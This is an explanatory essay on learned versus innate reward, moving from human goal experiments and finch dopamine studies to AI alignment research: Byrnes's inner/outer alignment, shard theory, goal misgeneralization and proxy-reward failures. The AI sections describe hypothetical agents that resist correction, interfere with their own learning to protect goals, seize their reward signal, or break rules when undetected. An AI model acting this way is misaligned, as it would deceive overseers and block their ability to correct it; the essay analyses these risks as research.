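Alcohol and cocaine alter the training signal chemically, and a learned goal may alter it too. Someone who places the last digit in a sudoku feels a small satisfaction, even though it brings them no food or money. Writing the same digit in a telephone number would not give them that satisfaction. If this kind of success trains the brain as food does, part of what counts as reward is learned, and the fixed signal is hard to separate from the learned values.

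### Pictures that stand for success

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether people can learn from an outcome that means success only because someone has just told them so. Participants learned by trial and error which choices were more likely to succeed. Success sometimes earned them points and sometimes produced an abstract fractal picture that they had just learned to treat as the goal and would not see on later trials.

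People learned from the pictures, though less well than from points. In brain scans, both kinds of success produced similar responses in the regions that dopamine neurons supply. In the upper inner part of the striatum, however, the prediction error after a goal picture was not statistically significant. The reward responses to the pictures were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as the person took in the goal. An earlier version of the study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people who learned well from goals also tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the set of abilities that includes holding information in mind. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the prefrontal cortex creates the reward response.

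The temporal-difference equations take the reward r as given, but here the brain has to work it out by comparing the picture on the screen with the goal in memory. Suppose a person values a choice at 0.75, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing follows the feedback. The choice succeeds and the goal picture appears. If the person remembers the goal, r is 1, the prediction error is 0.25 and the estimate rises to 0.875. If the person has mixed up the two pictures, r is 0, the error is −0.75 and the estimate falls to 0.375. The memory mistake causes the brain to treat a success as a failure before the prediction error forms.

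### The cost of remembering a goal

Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, investigated why people learn less well from pictures than from points. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six images. In some blocks a correct press produced "+1", and in others it produced a fractal that had been labeled "Goal" at the start of the trial.

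| Goal pictures | People | Correct, points | Correct, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Mix-ups of the kind in the example were rare. Participants had to press a separate key to "collect" each success, and they seldom collected the wrong picture. Working memory load mattered more, since keeping the same pair of pictures removed most of the gap. Molinaro and Collins attribute part of the remaining gap to the goal picture being less rewarding than a point. People rated it as slightly less rewarding, and in the best-fitting model for the fixed pictures it was worth 0.94 of a point on average, though that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference.

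The label also affected people's preferences. Those who saw the same pair throughout had liked the two pictures about equally before the instructions, but afterwards they preferred the goal picture by 0.65 points on a five-point scale.

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), Molinaro and Collins varied the load more finely. In one experiment, 54 people learned with one to four pairs of goal pictures in a block. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose, even though only one pair mattered on any trial, so nobody had to hold more in mind at once. In another experiment, 51 people learned with simple coloured shapes as feedback. In some blocks a single feature, such as the colour purple, separated success from failure, and in others people had to consider colour, shape and filling together. People learned the keys better when the goal had a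 simple rule, even though the shapes appeared equally often in both kinds of block.

Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a short rule, move it into long-term memory and then apply it without effort. They also found that people who collected successes faster in one condition than another tended to learn better there, although both could reflect how easy a person found the block. If their conclusion is right, people can learn and store a rule for what counts as reward, much as they do a value estimate.

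### A wrong note in a finch's song

The students in these experiments had years of experience with praise, marks and the word "goal". Zebra finches learn to meet a standard without any of these. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song, typically by 35 days of age, and then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days. He gets no food for singing well. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, the learner has to construct an internal reward function.

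In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 finches. While a bird sang a particular syllable, a speaker sometimes played a 50-millisecond sound over it. For 16 birds the sound was an artificial noise broadly resembling song, and for the other ten it was a piece of one of the bird's own syllables, played at the wrong moment.

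Seventeen neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by 75 per cent on average just after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, their firing rose by 77 per cent at the moment the distortion would have occurred. The researchers could trace 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, the part of the striatum that songbirds need to learn song, and 13 of those 14 showed the error response.

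When the researchers played clean and distorted versions of the song to birds that were not singing, the neurons did not distinguish between them, which suggests that the firing had not dropped just because the noise was unpleasant. The researchers also used the birds' own syllables, and a sound that is correct in one part of the song lowered dopamine activity in another part, which no fixed list of good and bad sounds could explain.

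The size of the response depended on what had happened before. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second. Clean versions should then produce errors of 0.5 and 0.2, and firing rose more for the first (67 per cent) than for the second (22 per cent). Distorted versions should produce errors of −0.5 and −0.8, but the dips in firing were about equally deep. In recordings with food and juice, firing is a similarly poor measure of how bad a disappointment is.

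### Where the standard comes from

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, looked for the same signal during ordinary practice. They measured dopamine in Area X in six young males from day 61 to day 100, without distorting anything, and analysed 25 syllables. For each attempt at a syllable, they calculated how close it came to the version the bird would sing as an adult, compared with the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. A bird's later attempts that day also tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. (An *Author correction* has since fixed an audio-processing error that affected 15.9 per cent of the sound data, without changing the conclusions.)

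Kasdin and colleagues judged quality by the bird's own future song, not the tutor's. This is a weakness because, if dopamine steers the song, the future song will resemble the attempts that came with high dopamine, whatever standard the brain was using. Their one result that bears directly on the tutor is that, while a young bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to its own, attempts with the element came with more dopamine than attempts without it.

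Dopamine rose after the bird's best attempts and fell after its worst, although both differed from its recent ones. These results also count against the idea that the bird only compares each sound with what it usually sings.

Dopamine can cause learning in adult birds. Artificially triggering its release in Area X when an adult bird sings a syllable at a high pitch makes the bird raise the pitch of that syllable. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, blocked dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences, and the adult song gradually deteriorated. Kasdin and colleagues say that an equivalent test in young birds is still needed to show that dopamine causes them to learn their song. All this evidence is consistent with dopamine signalling a prediction error, but what dopamine signals is disputed in finches too.

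The comparison probably takes place outside the dopamine neurons. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) studied an area in the bird's equivalent of cortex that receives auditory signals and projects to the part of the midbrain containing the dopamine neurons. Its neurons responded to disruptive sounds while the bird was singing but not at other times, and damage to the area impaired song learning. So the dopamine system seems to receive an evaluation of how well the bird has just sung, based on a learned memory of a song.

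### Whether the goal makes the reward

Molinaro and Collins argue in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023) that psychologists should define reward as a signal of how well an agent is doing relative to its current goal. Even food, they argue, is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a setpoint, such as a full stomach. In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield had similarly proposed that animals keep track of where they are and where they want to be, and value whatever closes the gap. On this view, some setpoints are cognitive, such as a target time for a marathon. A runner who finishes in 3 hours 55 minutes has beaten a goal of four hours but missed a goal of 3 hours 50 minutes.

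On this view, the prefrontal cortex supplies one of the quantities that determine r, so the reward function depends partly on what the learner is thinking. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests that a goal may also determine how an agent divides the world into states.

Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that the theory is somewhat circular. A goal determines what is rewarding, and the resulting reward makes the person more likely to choose that goal again. They think this loop could help explain habits and addiction. They also say it is an open question how the brain turns reaching a goal into a reward signal, which is the step the theory depends on most.

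On a more conservative reading, the reward rule is still innate, and a memory could be another input to it, like thirst. Evolution may have given finches a drive to match whatever song they memorised, and people a drive to reach whatever goal they have set. Learning would then supply only the particular song or goal.

There is some evidence for such drives. Finches sing even when no other bird is listening, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) report in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* that birds prevented from singing for a while become keener to sing, much as animals deprived of food become keener to eat. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues link people's choice of goals to learning progress, or how much they are improving. A drive to improve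 could be innate even if the skill being improved, such as juggling or chess, is not.

Innate circuits also seem to limit what a finch can take as its standard. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, had Bengalese finches foster young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that register these gaps and, during the learning period, fire selectively to zebra finch song. The standard's syllables therefore appear to be learned and its gaps largely innate.

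Another possibility is that the goal picture is not a reward but predicts one, such as the satisfaction of having done well. Either could cause a burst of dopamine at the picture, so recording dopamine alone can't separate the two. The prediction explanation works less well for a finch, which has had little chance to learn that good syllables lead to anything. But the tutor's song could have gained value in the nest, where young birds hear it while adults feed them and keep them warm.

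### Experiments that could decide

If disrupting the prefrontal cortex just after a person has learned which picture is the goal removed the reward response to the picture but not the response to points, this would show that the response to the picture depends on the goal. It would not show whether the goal creates the reward, because an innate drive to reach goals would also produce no response to the picture if the person had lost the goal.

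A better test would make a goal conflict with an innate reward. Researchers could tell people that a bitter taste means success and record from both the brainstem and the striatum. If the goal only adds a positive signal in the striatum while the brainstem responds to bitterness as usual, the innate signal is intact and the learned goal competes with it. If the brainstem's response changes too, a learned goal can change the output of the first-stage circuits, and the claim that learning changes them little would be wrong.

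Experiments in finches could test whether the memory of the song is separate from whatever makes matching it rewarding. If researchers silenced a candidate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and dopamine stopped responding to wrong notes that neurons in the auditory area still detected, that would be good evidence for a separate innate drive. If dopamine responded normally whichever innate circuit they silenced, the comparison with the remembered song would probably be supplying the signal by itself.

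Researchers could test whether the tutor's song is the standard by studying birds that copied it badly. An adult that habitually sings a syllable wrong will occasionally sing it more like the tutor did. More dopamine after those attempts would mean that the memory of the tutor's song is still the standard, while less would suggest that the bird's own settled song has replaced it.

### What a fixed signal would protect

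If goals help to define reward, the guarantee is weaker than the cautious claim implies. Protecting the innate circuits would not protect even the training signal, because a change of goal would change which events produce a positive prediction error. For example, someone who decides to collect every bottle cap ever made would get a small reward for each new one and would learn efficiently how to find more.

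If an innate drive supplies the reward, the rule stays fixed, but it covers only how well performance matches the goal. Suppose a zebra finch raised by a foster father of another species sings syllables that match his at 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its own species' at 0.2. A drive to match the memorised song will respond only to the first score. Practice may raise that score to 0.95, but the reward signal will not reflect the 0.2, although the drive presumably evolved to help finches learn their own species' song.

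On either reading, correcting the behaviour requires changing the standard, and further practice against the old one makes the problem worse. Changing the standard is easy for a student in the laboratory, who needs only a new label on a picture, but harder for a finch that has finished memorising and now practises alone. People fall somewhere in between. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe how strongly people hold on to goals they have chosen. They argue that this persistence often helps, partly because it keeps people going when no tangible reward is near. It would also keep people pursuing a bad goal.

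Innate circuits can still penalize the pursuit of some goals. A marathon runner with a broken foot feels pain on every step, regardless of the finishing time they hoped for. But singing another species' syllables doesn't make a finch hungry, cold or hurt, so those circuits don't penalize it.

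## Artificial agents with a fixed reward function and a learned value function

The designer of an artificial agent can write its reward function as code and never change it, so researchers know which part is fixed, whereas in a finch they have to infer where innate reward ends and learning begins. The agent can still learn the wrong values, and researchers can show this by training it, moving it to a new setting and observing what it pursues there.

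### Byrnes's proposed agent

Byrnes studies the risks of a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as versatile as a person, that learns the way a brain does. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes describes its main parts. Programmers write the reward function by hand, and it does the job of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The agent learns a world model from experience of what leads to what, and uses it to come up with plans. It also learns a value function, which scores each plan by predicting how much reward it will bring.

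Suppose the agent runs a warehouse and a parcel is late. The value function scores sending a van at 0.8 and waiting until tomorrow at 0.3, so the agent sends the van. The reward function then returns 0.5. As in an animal, this reward comes too late to affect the choice, but temporal-difference learning uses it to lower the estimate for sending vans.

Byrnes calls an agent *outer-aligned* if its reward function gives more reward when the agent does what its designer intended, and *inner-aligned* if its value function correctly predicts the reward that its plans would bring. An agent must have both properties to be trying to do what its designer intended. One program that learned to play Tetris clearly lacked outer alignment, because it survived forever by pausing the game. Pausing suited the reward it received, but that reward did not capture what the programmer wanted.

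Byrnes borrowed the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" from a 2019 paper that used them for a different arrangement, in which an outer search designs the whole learner, much as evolution designed the brain. In Byrnes's sense, "outer alignment doesn't guarantee inner alignment" means that keeping the reward signal fixed doesn't protect the learned values.

### Four routes to inner failure

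A history of rewards can fit more than one value function. Suppose a programmer penalises an AGI for lying and catches every lie. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" then predict the same rewards, so prediction errors cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the agent considers a lie that nobody would detect. If some earlier lies had gone undetected and unpenalised, which would also be an outer failure, the history would fit the second, worse rule better.

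The agent can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of a person who gets punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa from then on. The pain signal was accurate, but the person attributed it to the wrong twin. An agent is especially prone to this error if its world model has no concept that matches what the reward function measures, as with the rats that could not tell two wells apart.

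The meaning of a value can change when the agent's concepts change. An AGI that values doing what its programmer wants may at first assume the programmer has a single, consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people have conflicting wishes that depend on the situation, and it is no longer clear what the old goal requires. This is close to value drift, because the reward has not changed. Byrnes warns that it could happen after years of good behaviour.

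Finally, an agent that understands its own learning can interfere with it. An AGI that values obeying the law but dislikes having that value could rewrite its own code or, if the code is secure, deliberately think in ways that make the learning algorithm assign credit to the wrong things. Byrnes expects that agents would more often interfere to protect the goals they already have, since most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps pursuing them. An agent is too incompetent to resist correction early in training, but by the time it is competent enough, it needs to want its designers to be able to correct it.

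### The dilemma of seizing the reward signal

Byrnes argues that a perfectly accurate value function would be dangerous too.

Suppose an agent's ordinary work brings a reward of 10 a day, but it could break into its reward code and raise this to 1,000. An accurate value function scores the break-in at 1,000 a day, so the agent breaks in. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, from the idea of running a wire into the brain's reward circuits. If the value function scores the break-in at 0, the agent keeps working as its designer hoped, but the estimate is wrong by 1,000, so the agent is misaligned by Byrnes's definition.

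Byrnes concludes that designers should judge an update to the value function by whether it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designer intended, rather than by whether it improves reward prediction. This resolves the contradiction in the definitions, but the learning algorithm still learns only from the reward, so the designer needs another way to block unwanted updates.

### Updating desires too much or too little

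In 2025 Byrnes recast this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* as a choice about how far reward should reshape what an agent wants. The essay distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could slow or stop the updates to its desires.

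If those updates never stop, the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including the parts the designer got wrong. For example, if approval from people counts as reward, the agent might kidnap their families to force them to approve.

If the updates stop too soon, the agent is left with whatever it wanted at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or on chance. Byrnes worries more about how it would apply a vague concept such as "human flourishing" to situations its training never covered. A person unsure whether something counts as flourishing can imagine it and notice how they feel, which draws on their innate reactions again, but an AGI without human social instincts could not do this.

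Byrnes thinks stopping all the updates at a fixed time would be too crude, and looks for ways to block only some of them. Programmers could find a concept in the agent's world model, mark it as very desirable and prevent any later desire from outweighing it. The agent could also control its own experience, as people do when they refuse to try cigarettes because they might come to want them. These people give smoking a low value even though their reward circuits would respond to nicotine, so by Byrnes's definition they are inner-misaligned. Unlike the animal that avoided the wasps, they avoid the experience because they know it would change their estimate of its value.

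Byrnes also imagines someone partway through a long nuclear disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. An AGI could protect its goals in the same way, or more directly by changing its own learning rates. Its designers would welcome this if it already had the goals they intended, but otherwise it would be avoiding the experiences that could correct it.

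### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Almost every reward function in AI research depends only on what the agent does or what happens in the world, such as whether the agent wins at chess. Byrnes argues that an AGI trained this way would learn that it benefits from breaking rules as long as nobody notices, since undetected rule-breaking brings no penalty.

People don't always learn this lesson. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy someone's spouse a bubble tea in return for destroying a planet of happy aliens, and guarantees that nobody will find out. Byrnes would refuse, because just thinking about the aliens would feel bad. On this view, part of the human reward signal depends on what a person is thinking.

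The proposed mechanism starts with innate detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and other signs that a person is nearby. These train a learned predictor to recognise thoughts about people. The predictor can then trigger the innate reaction on its own, so a person can feel compassion for a friend in another country or for an imaginary alien.

However, the predictor must not learn from thoughts of an absent friend. Those thoughts never come with a face or a voice, so it would learn to stop responding to them. Byrnes suggests, as a hypothesis rather than an experimental result, that the predictor's learning rate is zero unless someone is actually present. One drawback is that a prediction could then trigger an innate reaction without being corrected, which may be what keeps a phobia going.

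One reader doubted that compassion explains so much, guessing that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting the offers. The reader argued that people mostly behave well because they depend on others and expect to be caught. Byrnes largely agreed, and said the argument requires only that some people would refuse, because that would prove such a reward function is possible. A reward that depends on thoughts is not necessarily safe. Byrnes puts curiosity in the same category and thinks it makes an AGI more dangerous.

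### Morality learned from culture

Another reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that people learn much of their morality from culture. The reader argued that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, and that universal compassion like that in utilitarianism came from people reasoning about their moral intuitions and extending them. Others then encountered these ideas often enough to feel them strongly. An AI system might similarly acquire good values from human writing. The reader would rather have the world run by something with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a randomly chosen human.

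Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they copy some people more than others, especially those they regard as high-status. Successful moral movements also appeal to something innate, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice.

The two views are largely compatible. Byrnes accepts that innate drives pull in several directions and may not determine the values a person ends up with. Defenders of slavery and abolitionists presumably had much the same innate circuits, so a fixed reward signal evidently allows very different moralities.

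Byrnes thought the language models of 2025 were basically fine, because they learned mainly by imitating human writing. He worried that training by reward would increasingly influence later systems.

### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, an account of how simple innate rewards could produce complicated human values. Like Byrnes, they hold that innate circuits can respond to a taste but not directly to a learned concept. Turner concludes that genes probably can't specify a direct fear of death, or a circuit that detects when people are thinking about their family.

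Pope and Turner explain how values form with the example of a baby and a pouch of apple juice. The baby happens to pick up the pouch and drink, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. Once the baby can keep track of things it can't see, it also learns to turn around for a pouch behind it. They call the collection of learned tendencies that steer the baby towards juice a "shard".

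A shard is most active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. Pope and Turner think this is why many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Most of the rewards that taught them to help children came when they were face to face with a child.

On this account, reward shapes what people value without becoming what they value. The baby was reaching for juice, not for activity in its reward circuits, so the reward strengthened reaching for juice. If the same person, as an adult, considers having a wire implanted to stimulate those circuits, they can foresee that they would then drink less juice, which is a reason against it because they like juice.

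If this is right, an agent could correctly predict that seizing control of its reward signal would bring enormous reward and still not want to do it. That would avoid one side of Byrnes's dilemma. But this protection may last only until the agent tries it. Animals can learn to stimulate their own reward circuits, and many people who would once have refused a drug become addicted after taking it.

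The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between people. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of many traits also rises with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest.

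But heritability is a poor guide to how a trait develops. Genes give nearly everyone two feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who lose a foot do so through an accident or some other environmental cause. High heritability can also arise indirectly. Byrnes suggests that someone whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing might not encounter those ideas until adulthood, in which case heritability would rise with age.

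Miller also pointed out that natural selection doesn't need to locate a concept in the brain, since it preserves whichever genes produce useful behaviour. Pope and Turner, who had never denied that genes influence values, replied that those genes still have to work through some mechanism, and that their own argument limits what the mechanism can be. Miller's evidence counts against the idea that everyone starts with identical rewards, but not against the idea that genes affect abstract values through simple rewards that differ from person to person.

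### Agents that ran past the coin

Experiments with simple game-playing agents were the first to show clearly that a correct reward function can produce the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points of reward for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

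The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to learn to pursue it. Training with the same reward function could therefore correct the mistake, but only if it included levels in which the two goals conflicted.

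These agents used the actor-critic method, and the two components made different mistakes. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location.

In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests and used up a key each time. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

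A success rate can hide this kind of failure, because a randomly placed coin may lie in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a newly trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is hard to say in general how much variety an agent needs in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

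### When rare corrections are not enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent can keep the wrong goal even if training sometimes penalises it. Suppose a simulated mouse can earn a reward of up to 1 in each maze by finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 per 1,000 mazes, so its average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible. Real training rarely finds the best behaviour, and if it stops at any behaviour within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at running to the corner.

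The same mouse could fail almost every time in new mazes where the cheese is usually somewhere else. The theorem shows only that this is possible. How likely it is depends on which goals a particular learning algorithm learns most easily.

The proposed remedy is to change which mazes the mouse trains on. *Regret* is the difference between the most reward the mouse could have earned and the reward it did earn. A second program finds the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest and trains the mouse on those. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program keeps moving the cheese until the mouse learns to look for it. In the ideal case, if training brings the mouse's worst-case regret within 0.01 of the minimum, its average reward will be within 0.01 of the best possible in any mixture of those mazes.

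In simple grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were less prone to the failure than standard training but did not always prevent it. They also require someone who can generate the rare mazes and a reward function that is correct in them. An animal learning alone has no second program to choose its tests and no direct measure of regret.

### Old goals that survive new training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents value after their training goal changes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained on a second goal for 3 million more. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects,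 and recorded which object each agent reached first.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choice between two objects from the difference in their scores. They correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores.

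The agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89 per cent of the time.

Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. The second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents never had the chance to reach the old object and learn that it no longer earned a reward. This may be another case of a value that persists because the agent never encounters evidence against it.

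If both goals were red, for example, the agent came to value red more but learned less about the second goal's shape. This resembles blocking in animals. As a result, two agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders could end up with very different preferences. Brown and Young drew on the psychology of conditioning to build a model with a few adjustable parameters for each agent. The model predicted the agents' preferences well from their training histories.

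### Treating means as ends

The reward functions in these experiments were correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when some of an agent's reward comes from value, so that the agent is rewarded for a useful step as well as for the result. It proves that mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

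The example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which gives no reward. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose the chance of leaving is 1 per cent and the goal's reward is 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average the agent can achieve. The lowest average is −1 per step, which it gets by staying in the middle state.

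The middle state is unpleasant but valuable, because the goal is next. Its value is the reward the agent will collect over the next two steps, −1 + 100, minus what it would earn in two average steps, 2 × 0.97. That comes to about 97 more than the value of the common state. Now suppose that the agent's reward function mixes true reward r with value V:

proxy reward = (1 − β)r + βV

Here β is the share that comes from value. With β at 3 per cent, the three states look like this:

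| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 97 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99 | 100 |

A full cycle now earns about 102 in proxy reward over 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1.9 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay in the middle state forever and receive a true reward of −1 per step, even though the proxy reward for each state is within 3 of the true reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

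A temporal-difference learner with the true reward function would not stay stuck in the middle state. With γ = 1, each step there would produce an error of −1 + V − V = −1, so the estimated value of staying would fall until it was lower than that of moving on. With the proxy, staying yields high reward, so this correction disappears. The agent's estimates may predict the proxy perfectly, so Byrnes would call this an outer failure.

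A reward function that a program learns from people's choices can easily come to include value in this way. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for the sake of her health. An AI assistant that assumes she chose what she enjoys will conclude that she likes vegetables, when it might have helped her more by finding a healthier ice cream. They proved that if people choose between single steps according to where those steps will eventually lead, a standard learning method treats the value of each state as its reward, so the reward function it learns consists entirely of value.

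The theorem applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the real reward is rare and the agent can keep repeating a step towards it. They cite a 2018 study in which agents played Atari games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, and the learned reward function rewarded it for getting close. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. More practice with the same reward function would only have strengthened this behaviour, so someone had to notice that the agent never took the key.
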